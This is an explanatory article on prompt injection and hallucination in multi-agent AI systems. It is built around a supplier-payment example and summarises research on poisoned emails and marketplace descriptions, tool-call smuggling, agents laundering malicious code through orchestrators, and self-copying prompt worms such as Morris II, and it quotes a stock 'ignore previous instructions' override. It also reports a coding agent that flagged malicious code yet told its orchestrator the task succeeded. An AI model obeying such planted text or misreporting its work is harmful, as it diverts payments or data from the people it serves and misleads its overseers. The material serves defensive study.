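# Prompt injection and hallucination in multi-agent AI systems, and the defences against each

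## What are multi-agent systems, prompt injection and hallucination?

A multi-agent system consists of two or more AI agents that pass each other messages, tasks or shared memory. An agent is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that repeatedly reads inputs, calls software tools and sends messages until it completes a task. Some of these systems are now very large. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, described a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem while sharing one database.

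Because agents act on what they read, a bad sentence in one message can cause an action elsewhere in the system. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text that a model follows as an instruction. In hallucination, the model itself produces a plausible statement that is false or unsupported, without any attacker being involved.

### How an agent reads and acts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When it writes a response, it can draw only on its training and on what is in its context window. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and gives a maximum of a million tokens for recent Claude models. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates that to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The model processes the whole window again at every turn, so a sentence that entered at the first step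 can still influence the output at the fiftieth, unless the surrounding software has cleared or summarised it.

On its own, a model only produces text. To do anything else, it needs tools, which are functions run by ordinary software, such as a database search or a bank transfer. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the process. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the form each request must take. To call a tool, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. Outside code runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Because the model never runs anything itself, ordinary code could always refuse a request before running it.

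Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, describe the full cycle of an agent's operation. The agent receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request. It may then fetch documents from a database or reason about a plan. Next it generates a tool call, the environment executes the call, and the result is added to the context before the cycle repeats. Wang and colleagues class the system prompt and the user's request as trusted input and the tool results as untrusted, since the developer does not fully control where those results come from. Trusted input, tool results and messages from other agents all end up in the same context.

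### Orchestrators, chains, stars and meshes

Take a company that automates its supplier payments. An orchestrator, the agent that divides a task and combines the results, receives the instruction to pay the invoices due this week. It directs three other agents:

- The reading agent opens suppliers' emails and extracts the supplier's name, the goods, the amount and the bank account number.
- The checking agent compares each invoice with the purchase order, the company's own record of what it ordered and at what price.
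- The payment agent sends the transfer through the bank's software interface. It identifies itself with an access token, a secret string that the bank accepts as proof of who is calling. (This has nothing to do with the tokens a model reads.)

This arrangement is a star, with every message passing through the orchestrator at the centre. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends the star as the starting point for most uses. Each subordinate agent works in its own context window and returns only condensed findings, which keeps the orchestrator's window free for the overall task, but details often disappear after several handoffs. In the invoice system, the orchestrator receives only the reading agent's short record of a supplier's email, never the email itself.

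In a chain, the reading agent would pass its record to the checking agent, which would pass it to the payment agent. In a mesh, any agent can message any other. A chain or star of *n* agents has *n* − 1 links, while a full mesh has *n*(*n* − 1)/2. That means three links or six for the four agents here, and 999 or 499,500 for a thousand agents. An error can travel along any of these links.

Agents can also coordinate without messages by using shared memory, a database or set of files that they all read and write. Anthropic's guide lists one advantage of this as the other agents being able to keep working if one stops. Shared memory can also outlast the task. If the reading agent saved a supplier's account number there, next month's payment run could use that number without anyone opening an email.

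However, Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* acknowledges that developers often use several agents where a single agent would do the job better.

### The two connection standards

Developers once had to write custom code to connect each agent to each tool or other agent. Two open standards now replace much of that code.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to USB-C, one plug for many devices. The project's July 2026 release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. It includes a sample call, a short structured message that gives the method ("tools/call"), the tool ("search") and the argument ("otters"). In the new version, the message header also includes the tool's name, so a company's gateway can authorise or route a call without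 parsing the contents.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for connecting agents to each other. An agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it, which other agents use to decide what tasks to delegate to it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), Google launched the standard in April 2025, more than 150 organisations now back it, and the first stable version, released in March 2026, has cryptographically signed cards that let agents verify each other's identity.

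The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* uses a car repair shop to illustrate the division of labour between the two standards. A mechanic agent uses MCP to run a diagnostic scanner, and A2A to ask a parts supplier's agent whether a part is in stock. In the invoice system, the reading agent would fetch emails over MCP and the orchestrator would assign jobs over A2A. Both standards govern how a message travels and help establish who sent it, but neither checks whether the account number in the message is correct.

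### Prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into, say, a web form and the database runs it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a company that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

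An injection is direct when the attacker is the person typing to the model. It is indirect when the attacker plants the text in content that the system will read, as the job candidate does. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the user was the attacker. Greshake and colleagues showed, using Microsoft's Bing Chat (which then ran on GPT-4), that an outsider with no access to a system could take control of it. When Bing Chat read the user's open web page through the browser's sidebar, text invisible to the user could steer the chatbot. They listed emails, code libraries and images as other routes, and noted that a short injection can tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. They also noted that the attacker might not need to script the attack in detail, because a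 model given only a goal might work out the steps.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) treats the two forms as one class. The distinction is still worth keeping for the invoice system, because the employee who asks for the payment run is on the victim's side and the attacker needs only an email account.

Prompt injection is possible because of how a language model produces text. Software joins the system prompt, the user's request and any fetched content into one sequence of tokens. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token given all the tokens so far, *x*₁ to *x*ₜ, written P(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ). The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step. The model has no separate input for commands, and nothing in the computation stops the words of an email from affecting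 which tool the model calls next.

Older technologies had the same problem and solved it by separating commands from data. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) explains that telephone networks used to carry control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. From the 1980s a new signalling system sent the commands over a different channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases have a similar fix, the parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's data to the engine separately so that the engine never interprets the data as a command. David C argues that a language model has nowhere to make this separation, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

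Developers label the parts of the sequence with role tags, which *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes as marking whether text comes from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. The tags are themselves tokens, so the model has to learn in training to give the tagged text the right weight. This can fail in two ways. A model may mistake a web page for something its user wrote, or it may identify the page correctly and follow its instructions anyway. Both failures look the same in the output. The paper traces injection to the first and finds that the degree of confusion predicts which attacks succeed. Wang and colleagues explain injection in terms of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens. In their account, the attacker's text draws attention away from the system prompt.

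David C concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection, and suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The payment agent would be a useful deputy for an attacker because it can move money.

Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to break its maker's content policy and produce material it was trained to refuse, often by describing a fictional scenario in which the rules do not apply. An injection overrides the developer's or user's instructions, and the planted request may be innocuous in itself. "Use this bank account instead" breaks no content policy, so a model that no one could talk into explaining how to build a bomb might still obey it. The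 two overlap when a jailbreak works by impersonating a more privileged role, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* counts such jailbreaks as injections.

Researchers usually score attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. If an attacker sends the invoice system 100 poisoned emails and one of them changes an account number, the rate is 1%, but that one change may be all the attacker wants. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, or about 63% for 100 attempts at a 1% rate. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the chance can be higher if the attacker learns from each failure, or lower if they resend an email that the model reliably ignores. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol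 Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) collects rates of 50% to 100% from eight studies published between 2023 and 2025, but its table leaves out how many attempts each attacker had and mixes injections with jailbreaks and other attacks. The table shows that these models were easy to attack, but not much about which attack was worst.

### Hallucination

A hallucination can either contradict its source or lack support in it. If an invoice gives an account number ending in 4471 and the agent reading it writes 4417, the agent has contradicted the source, which researchers often call an intrinsic hallucination. If the invoice gives no account number and the agent supplies one, the number is unsupported, which they often call an extrinsic hallucination. An unsupported statement can turn out to be true, but nothing the agent read justified it. Contradictions are easier to catch because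 anyone with the invoice can compare the two numbers, whereas catching an unsupported number requires noticing that the invoice doesn't give one.

A model that faithfully copies a wrong number out of a forged invoice has not hallucinated. The falsehood was already in the document.

Anthropic's lesson on context attributes most incorrect answers to missing, wrong or poor-quality context, which is at least part of the explanation. Such errors could pass between AI systems even before agents became common. Greshake and colleagues mention that in early 2023 search chatbots cited each other's misinformation, with no attacker involved.

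### One wrong payment, three causes

Suppose a supplier is owed $18,400, and the money goes to the wrong account.

In case A, the supplier's invoice arrives in an email that an attacker has tampered with. Using white text on a white background, the attacker has added a line that says the supplier has changed banks and tells whoever processes the invoice to record a new account number. An employee who opened the email would see nothing odd, but the reading agent reads the line with the rest of the email and records the attacker's number. The checking agent finds that the goods and the amount match the purchase order, which does not list a bank account. The orchestrator approves the record, and the payment agent sends the money to the attacker's account. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a similar attack, in which an agent collects the month's invoices for the accounts department and a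 malicious file contains instructions for it to send other documents to the attacker.

In case B, the email is genuine, but the supplier forgot to include its bank details. The reading agent fills the record's account number field with invented digits that look right. Many invented numbers would fail the bank's validity checks, but this one happens to belong to a stranger. The goods and the amount match the purchase order as before, and the payment goes through.

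In case C, an intruder copies the payment agent's access token from a poorly protected server and uses it to order the transfer directly. The token is valid, so the bank pays. No model makes an error, and the theft would have worked just as well if the payment agent had been an ordinary script with no language model. In all three cases, the company's bank statement shows the same $18,400 payment to an account that does not belong to the supplier.

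## What separates a threat to meaning from a lower-level attack?

A better model might have saved the $18,400 in case A, where the reading agent obeyed a hidden line in an email, and in case B, where it invented an account number. It would have made no difference in case C, because the intruder with the stolen token never interacted with a model. Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, bases two definitions on this contrast. An attack is structural if, whatever language model the platform runs, the attacker has some way to carry it out that succeeds with probability 1. An attack is semantic if its probability of success depends on the model.

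Lower-level, or structural, attacks exploit code, protocols, credentials or networks. Semantic attacks do harm through the content of messages that pass the system's technical checks. A structural attack succeeds every time, whichever model the platform runs, while a semantic attack's probability of success varies from one model to another.

Louck considers three attackers: a rogue service that controls all the content it serves, someone who can read network traffic or server logs, and someone who can send several requests at once. Breaking the cryptography or taking over the whole platform is out of scope.

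### Thirty-three vulnerabilities in agent commerce

Louck examined three platforms that let agents find services and pay for them. CoralOS is a server that an organisation hosts itself to coordinate agents. Fetch.ai's uAgents is a framework for agents on separate machines, which find each other through a shared directory. AP2, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, relies on signed payment mandates, and Louck studied its sample code. The three have 33 vulnerabilities between them: 11 in CoralOS, 8 in uAgents and 14 in AP2. One of the 33 is a combination of three others. The remaining 32 fall into five structural classes by root cause:

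- The software accepts content from a registry, a directory of available agents, without checking that nobody has altered it (3 vulnerabilities).
- It takes a payment address from a source it has not verified (3).
- It puts credentials where other people can read them, such as in web addresses and logs (4).
- It checks a payment's status and acts on it in two separate steps, so another request can slip in between (9).
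- It fails to enforce what each caller may do (13).

A sixth class, semantic, covers agent descriptions that contain instructions for a model to obey. None of the 33 attacks has this as its main class, because the only one that uses it starts with an unchecked registry.

One of the simplest attacks exploits how CoralOS pays agents on other servers. To hire one, CoralOS requests a wallet address from the agent's server and passes the reply to the payment contract without checking it. Louck ran CoralOS's own code against a rogue server, and the code accepted the attacker's address as the payee. No model takes part in this step, so none could have refused. The test stopped before any money moved.

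The paper's headline 100% success rate covers only the attacks that Louck ran against live software, about a third of the list. The evidence for most of the others comes from reading the code, which is enough to show that a bug will occur every time but is weaker evidence of how many deployed systems have it. For example, three of the 14 AP2 vulnerabilities exist in the Python version of Google's sample code but not in the Go version.

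### A defence for the structural classes

Louck also built a defence called PCAT (Protocol-level Commerce Agent Trust), a program that intercepts and inspects web traffic between the agents and the commerce services. PCAT rejects registry responses that lack a valid signature, ties payment addresses to verified identities, handles competing payment requests one at a time, blocks forged requests from other websites and checks who may call sensitive tools. In Louck's tests, the attack success rate fell to 0% for four of the five structural classes, with no false alarms on 10,000 harmless requests. For exposed credentials, PCAT can only issue a warning, because the platform itself has to stop putting them in web addresses.

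PCAT covers four of the five classes, but 14 of the 33 vulnerabilities lie outside the traffic it inspects. For example, uAgents stores private keys unencrypted on disk. The before-and-after comparison covers ten attacks. The identity check needs an identity lookup service, and without one PCAT logs the suspicious payment but lets it through.

PCAT deliberately does not address semantic attacks. A valid signature on an agent's description proves who published it, but a model can still obey a malicious instruction in the description.

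### Delivery and effect

The paper opens with an attack whose classification seems to contradict the paper's own definitions. An agent booking a business trip looks up a payment service in a marketplace. The service's description includes a fake compliance note telling agents to send all payments to the attacker's address for "regulatory audit purposes". Louck counts this attack among the 33 structural vulnerabilities, yet reports that some models noticed the trick and refused, which makes the attack semantic under the paper's definitions.

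The contradiction disappears once the attack is split into two events, as Louck does later in the paper. The first is delivery: CoralOS fetches the poisoned description and accepts it unsigned, which happens every time with any model. Then comes the effect, when a model reads the description and adopts the attacker's address. The attacker gets paid only if both happen, so

*p*(*L*) = P(delivery) × P(effect | delivery, *L*).

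With P(delivery) equal to 1, *p*(*L*) depends only on the model's behaviour. The full attack is therefore semantic, although it needs a structural flaw to reach the model.

To measure the effect alone, Louck gave the poisoned description to eight models from five providers. The planted note came in three versions, disguised as a compliance rule, a technical override or an order from someone in authority. Louck tested each version on each model 20 times at each of three temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is), for a total of 1,440 trials that cost 72 cents. An attack counted as successful only if the model chose the attacker's address as the payee, so quoting the address in a refusal did not count.

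GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the attacker's address in 100% of trials, Mistral Large in 99%, GPT-4o in 68% and Llama 3.3 70B in 10%. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never chose it. The platform and the planted text were the same throughout, so the differences between models clearly indicate a semantic attack.

Models with no successful attacks in 180 trials may still be vulnerable. The 95% confidence interval for such a model's true rate runs up to 2%, and the trials used only three planted notes, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who keeps rewriting the note until one version works. Louck attributes the resistance to alignment training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests, rather than to size, partly because the small Claude 3 Haiku resisted every time. That may be right, but finished models from five companies differ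 in many ways besides alignment training, and the trials can't isolate its effect.

Delivery and harm are also separate in Case A. The company's mail server delivers the tampered invoice every time, but the hidden line does harm only if the agent reading it obeys. CoralOS could block delivery by requiring signatures from its marketplace, but the company can't do the same because its accounts inbox exists to receive invoices from outsiders.

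### Why certainty is the wrong test

Some lower-level attacks, such as those that exploit a race condition, don't succeed every time. Suppose a payment token is good for one purchase. The server checks that nobody has spent the token, makes the payment and then marks the token as spent. If two requests both pass the check before the server marks the token, the server pays twice.

Louck reproduced such a race from AP2's sample code and ran it 200 times in each setting. With two server processes and a gap of 0.1 milliseconds between the check and the mark, the token paid twice in 30% of trials. A gap of 2 milliseconds raised this to 57%, and starting both requests in sync raised it to 100%. No language model affected the outcome. At natural timing, the race fits neither definition, since *p*(*L*) is below 1 but doesn't vary with *L*.

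Louck keeps the race condition in the structural class by letting the attacker control the timing, since the definition requires only that some way of carrying out the attack is certain to succeed. This is consistent, but it makes the label depend on how precisely an attacker can time two requests over a real network. It seems simpler to drop the requirement of certainty and call an attack lower-level whenever *p*(*L*) is the same for every model, whether it is 30% or 100%.

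Measured rates alone still can't classify every case. If Louck had tested only GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fake compliance note would have had a 100% success rate on both and would have looked structural. A more reliable test is to imagine replacing the model with a script that does the same job by fixed rules. The stolen token in case C and the double payment would work just as well against the script. The compliance note would not, because a script that reads the payment address from its proper field would ignore the surrounding text.

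The two labels identify which part of a system failed, but the defence can go in a different part. In the invoice system, a few lines of ordinary code could refuse any account number that is not on the company's list of approved suppliers. This would stop the payment in case A even though the reading agent had obeyed the attacker. Louck's claim that "no protocol patch prevents a semantic attack" is therefore too strong. The paper itself mentions an exception, a list of permitted payment destinations, which none of the three platforms has by default.

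### Failures without an attacker

Case B doesn't involve an attack, so the definitions have to cover failures in general, with *p*(*L*) as the probability that something goes wrong. Hallucination then counts as semantic, because some models invent account numbers more often than others, and a script that found the field empty would leave it empty or stop with an error.

One of Louck's 33 vulnerabilities fits only this wider definition. When a uAgents agent first starts, the software mistakenly generates two wallet keys, gives one to the agent and saves the other. After a restart, the agent loads the saved key and can no longer access any money sent to its original wallet. This happens without an attack and with any model.

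A second distinction is therefore necessary, between failures that an adversary causes and failures that arise on their own. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) draws it for individual agents. In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" component is one that may send wrong or inconsistent messages. The paper divides Byzantine agents into two groups that don't overlap. A faulty agent follows the agreed protocol but gives wrong answers because of internal errors, limited ability or uncertainty. An adversarial agent ignores the protocol and may, for instance, send different answers to different neighbours. The other agents see only the messages, and cannot tell from these which kind of agent sent them. A faulty agent may be Byzantine only temporarily, since it may correct its answer after seeing better ones from other agents.

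*SentinelAgent* (2025), which describes a monitoring system for groups of agents, lists three sources of threats: outside attackers, poor system design and failures of the language model. The last two can arise without malicious intent.

The reading agent in case A is hard to classify under Lee and colleagues' definition. It works normally and sends its record in the usual format, so it resembles a faulty agent, but the wrong number is exactly the one the attacker wanted. Threats are better classified by how the particular error came about, since an attacker chose the error in case A but nobody did in case B.

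Accidental failures and attacks require different measures of risk. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the system fails on input *x*. The risk of accidental failure is the average of *f*(*x*) over the emails that the company ordinarily receives, while the risk from attacks is the largest *f*(*x*) among all the emails that an attacker could write. A reading agent that makes one mistake in 10,000 ordinary invoices might be accurate enough for routine use and still fail every time it reads one particular sentence, which an attacker can send repeatedly. Errors caused by an attacker can also be harder to detect. A bank's validity checks will catch many account numbers that the agent invents, but they won't catch an attacker's number if it belongs to a working account.

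The two distinctions together give a grid with a place for each version of the wrong payment:

| | An attacker chooses the error | No attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic: depends on how a model reads or writes | Case A: hidden text in an invoice changes the account number | Case B: the reading agent invents an account number |
| Lower-level: would also happen to a script | Case C: an intruder uses a stolen access token | The uAgents software saves the wrong wallet key |

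Failures in the right-hand column are often called "stochastic", meaning random. The term suits hallucination well enough, but not the wallet bug, which is completely predictable.

### Hardware faults that look like hallucinations

Some failures start in one row of the grid and cause damage in the other. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when errors in computer memory corrupt a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. In each faulty run, the researchers flipped two of the bits that encode one randomly chosen weight. They flipped two because the memory in modern AI chips can correct a single flipped bit. The weight stayed corrupted for the whole run, while the tools and the rest of the software worked normally.

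The experiment consisted of 6,814 runs on three sets of tasks, and more than 4,300 of the runs had a fault. Most of the failures were easy to spot. In a "token storm", the model repeated a single token until it reached its output limit. No agent recovered from a token storm on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Agents did better with malformed tool calls, often by rereading the tool's specification and correcting the request, but they completed the task in only 3.3% to 25.9% of those runs, depending on the model. On a set of smart-home commands, the faults lowered accuracy only from 75.6% to 71.4% but increased the average length of the output by 51.3%.

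A few faults were much harder to notice because the model stayed fluent and produced a valid tool call with the wrong content, such as a misread number or an unjustified change to a transaction. Rubey and colleagues give examples of these errors but do not report how often they occurred.

Taken literally, Louck's definition would make these failures semantic, because the harm a fault does varies with the model, even though a damaged memory cell is a very low-level cause. As with the poisoned marketplace description, it helps to classify the cause and the effect separately. Here the cause is lower-level and involves no attacker, and the effect is semantic. In the invoice system, a flipped bit could lead the reading agent to write 4417 instead of 4471, and the orchestrator could not tell this from an ordinary hallucination.

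Some defences, such as comparing the record with the original invoice, would catch the wrong digits whether a hallucination or a damaged weight produced them. Repeating the task is less dependable. A second run on the same machine would use the same damaged weight. An undamaged copy of the model on another machine would avoid the hardware fault, but it was trained the same way and might well repeat a hallucination.

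Hardware faults can also make prompt injection easier. Averaged over many random faults, the success rate of injections on AgentDojo changed by less than two percentage points. Rubey and colleagues then tested one fault that had caused an injection to succeed across the whole benchmark. The success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% on tasks involving the workplace chat program Slack. The model's performance on ordinary tasks stayed about the same, so routine use would not have revealed the problem. Because they picked this fault for its effect, the result doesn't show how common such faults are.

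### One tool call, two readings

Refusing a bad tool call before it runs protects the system only if the code that checks the call and the code that runs it interpret it the same way. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) found that they often don't. Models write tool calls in JSON, a text format for structured data, and several programs may parse the same text before the tool runs. The JSON standard leaves some choices open, such as what to do when a field appears twice. Most pairs among the 17 parsers and validators in the study disagreed about some inputs.

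An attacker can exploit the disagreement by writing a call that the checking program reads as harmless and the executing program reads as something else. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz call this tool-call smuggling. In a simulated airline task, the checking program approved cancelling the user's reservation, but the executing program cancelled another customer's. The log recorded only the approved cancellation. In the invoice system, the checking program would read the supplier's account number and the bank's software would read the attacker's.

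The airline attack is a lower-level attack, because the attacker altered the call on its way from the model to the tool and could have done the same to a call from a script. It resembles a threat to meaning in that one piece of text is interpreted in two ways, but the two interpretations come from conventional programs that each behave as documented.

The answer changes if the attacker can only plant text for the model to read, because the model then has to pass the ambiguous text on. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested ten models and found that none copied a repeated or disguised field into the structure of the call. The models did copy such text when it belonged inside an argument that contained JSON. The researchers replayed 84 of these calls for each of two forms of ambiguous text, and a checking program and an executing program disagreed on 82 calls for one form and 72 for the other.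 This version of the attack is delivered through meaning but takes effect at a lower level, the reverse of the marketplace attack.

Conventional code can fix the flaw for both routes. If one program parses the call once, keeps only the approved fields and passes on the result in a form that nobody can alter, the checking and executing programs can't interpret the call differently. This method stopped all 7,412 malicious inputs that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz created.

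### Where other taxonomies put hallucination

Most published taxonomies have a clear category for prompt injection, but they tend to omit hallucination or put it in a category designed for something else.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts threats by which of seven layers of the system they exploit: the model, its reasoning, its memory, its tools, coordination with other agents, the supply of outside software, and governance. Indirect prompt injection belongs to the tool layer because agents treat what tools return as fact. Chu argues that the layers show where a defence should go. An older list labelled two real incidents "insecure plugin design", although they need different defences. In one, a malicious tool server secretly copied emails, which calls for verifying software before installing it. In the other, a project file made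 a coding assistant run an attacker's code, which calls for isolating what tools return.

Chu also argues that a defence confined to one layer cannot detect an attack whose harmful content lies entirely in another. This follows almost directly from how Chu defines the layers, and Chu acknowledges that many serious attacks cross several of them. Chu doesn't list hallucination in any layer. The nearest match is "drift", in which harmful behaviour builds up gradually without any planted content, but a single invented account number doesn't fit that description.

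OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, publishes separate lists for language-model applications and for agents. Its newest list for applications, released in August (OWASP, 2026), does include hallucination, under the heading of misinformation. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first and misinformation is seventh. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* notes that misinformation has climbed from ninth.

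OWASP's agent list (2025) starts with "agent goal hijack", which includes hidden prompts that make an assistant leak data. The list covers hallucination indirectly, in an entry on cascading failures. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) describes these as a single error or false signal in one agent that spreads to others, which would cover case B without requiring an attacker. But the entry is about how an error spreads, and an agent working alone can also invent an account number.

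OWASP's separate guide to threats in multi-agent systems had the opposite gap. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) criticised it for treating hallucinations as isolated events and leaving out how they pass between agents. The paper proposed a new category. In its example, one agent invents a software function and a verifying agent accepts it because it has trusted the first agent in the past.

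Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, comes closest to the grid. It divides failures into safety and security, and into those unique to agents and those already found in other AI systems. Hallucination is an existing safety failure, and indirect prompt injection is an existing security failure. But the taxonomy separates safety from security by the kind of harm, not by whether there was an attacker. A security failure compromises the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, while a safety failure typically harms users or society. Case B could be either, since the invented number harms the company and compromises the integrity of its payment records.

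A year later, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven categories, including goal hijacking and abuse of tool protocols. All seven concern attacks or information that helps attackers, and none is a form of hallucination. They draw on twelve months of red teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red teams are good at finding what an attacker can make an agent do, but they have little reason to count the mistakes agents make when not under attack.

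## How does prompt injection spread from one agent to another?

In case A, the hidden line enters through a tool result when the email software returns the supplier's message. Only the reading agent sees the line. Once that agent writes the attacker's account number into its record, the other agents treat the record as another agent's finished work, and the orchestrator passes it along until the payment agent acts on it.

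Only the first agent receives the attack as an instruction, and what it passes on is a wrong number. A filter that searched the messages between agents for suspicious instructions would therefore find none. Making the payment agent's model immune to injection wouldn't help either, because that agent never receives an injected instruction.

Attackers can also spread the instruction itself by getting each agent to copy the planted text into its output. This is harder, since every agent along the way has to obey, but it lets the attacker give orders to agents that never read outside content.

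### Trust in a colleague's report

Agents in a team have to trust each other's output to some extent, or they would repeat each other's work. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, showed that an attacker can use this trust to choose which agent acts next. Along with their results, agents exchange error messages and progress reports, which an orchestrator uses to decide what to do. In the attack, a web page or file contains a false error report. The agent that opens it relays the error, and the orchestrator tries to fix the supposed problem by calling the agent that runs code, which then runs the attacker's code. Triedman and colleagues describe the deceived agent as "laundering" the attacker's request, because the request reaches the orchestrator looking like a trusted agent's output.

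The tests covered three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, although Crew AI worked only with the two OpenAI models. Averaged over models, a malicious web page caused the systems to run the attacker's code in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the framework and the type of orchestrator. The systems built on GPT-4o never ran such code when a user asked for it directly, but they ran it in 58% to 90% of trials with the web page.

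Some attacks succeeded even though one agent recognised the danger. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent wrote warnings next to the malicious code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code.

Triedman and colleagues' attack is an indirect prompt injection by the usual definition, because the attacker's text arrives in a web page and steers a model. They present it as distinct, partly because three older injection templates succeeded in at most 1% of trials. That comparison shows that stock phrases written for single agents failed against these teams, and that text written with a team in mind did much better.

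### Delegation to an agent with more authority

Hostile text that reaches the reading agent can lead to a payment, even though that agent can't move money, because the payment agent acts on what the reading agent writes. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe the same pattern in systems where some agents can only handle files and messages while others can run any code. They tested three open-source frameworks, which they left unnamed while the maintainers worked on fixes, and found that a weak agent's requests led a more powerful agent to act for the attacker.

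The tools of the agent that reads the hostile text therefore don't limit the damage. Let *T*ⱼ be the tools of agent *j*, and let *R*(*i*) contain agent *i* and every agent that acts on its output, directly or through others. The most that an attacker who controls agent *i* could reach is

reach(*i*) = the union of *T*ⱼ over all *j* in *R*(*i*).

In a star topology, where the orchestrator acts on every report and directs every other agent, an attacker could reach every tool in the system. Whether the attacker gets that far depends on how many agents comply and on what ordinary code prevents.

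### Instructions that copy themselves

A computer worm is a program that spreads by copying itself. In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built one from ordinary text, called Morris II. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes three parts of the planted text: one to gain priority over the model's other instructions, one to make the model repeat the whole text in its output, and one containing the harmful task. The target was an email assistant that stores incoming messages and looks up old ones when it drafts a reply. If a reply contained the planted text, the recipient's assistant would store it too, without the recipient clicking on anything.

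The researchers tested the Morris II worm on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails are public. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. Morris II was a laboratory demonstration, and no one had found it on public email systems.

Morris II travelled between different people's assistants. Later that year, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) applied the idea within a single team of agents. The agents worked in a chain, in which one opened an email, PDF or web page and others, such as a summariser and an editor, refined the result. All of them ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lee and Tiwari compared self-copying text with text containing only a request for the first agent to pass on one instruction.

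When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, the simpler text rarely got past the second agent. The self-copying text got further, although its success rate was about 20% lower than when every agent saw the full history. For data theft, which required compromising at least three agents with different jobs, the simpler text did about 8% better on average than the self-copying text when agents shared full histories and the team had more than three members. Lee and Tiwari think the self-copying text did worse because the agents had to reproduce it on top of an already complicated task.

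GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted infection more often than GPT-4o, largely because it was less able to carry out the injected instructions. Attacks on GPT-4o that failed usually did so because the model ignored them (66% of failures with self-copying text). That figure was 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where more of the attacks failed because the model made errors or did nothing.

Lee and Tiwari also tried labelling each message with the name of the agent that sent it. On its own, this reduced the attack's success rate by only 5%. Agents still followed injected instructions in messages labelled as coming from another agent, so mistaking those messages for the user's was not the whole problem.

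### What a summary removes

Agents often condense or rephrase what they pass on, which can stop an injected prompt from spreading. Zha and Wang note that a summary may weaken the planted text's tone of authority, drop some of its steps or leave out the instruction to copy it. They built a system that rewrites attack text until it survives being condensed or rephrased, but they withheld the examples and gave few figures, so it is hard to tell how much protection summaries still offer.

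Summarising would probably have stopped a worm, but it offers no such protection in case A. The reading agent's record omits the white text, the sender's address and anything else in the email that might have looked odd. It keeps the account number because a payment record is supposed to include one. The summary therefore removes the evidence of where the number came from.

### Memory and configuration files

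An injection normally lasts only as long as the hostile text, or something derived from it, remains in a model's context. It can last much longer if an agent writes it to a file that an agent will read later. Zha and Wang express this as a sequence in time,

*W*(*f*) ≺ *R*(*f*) ≺ *A*,

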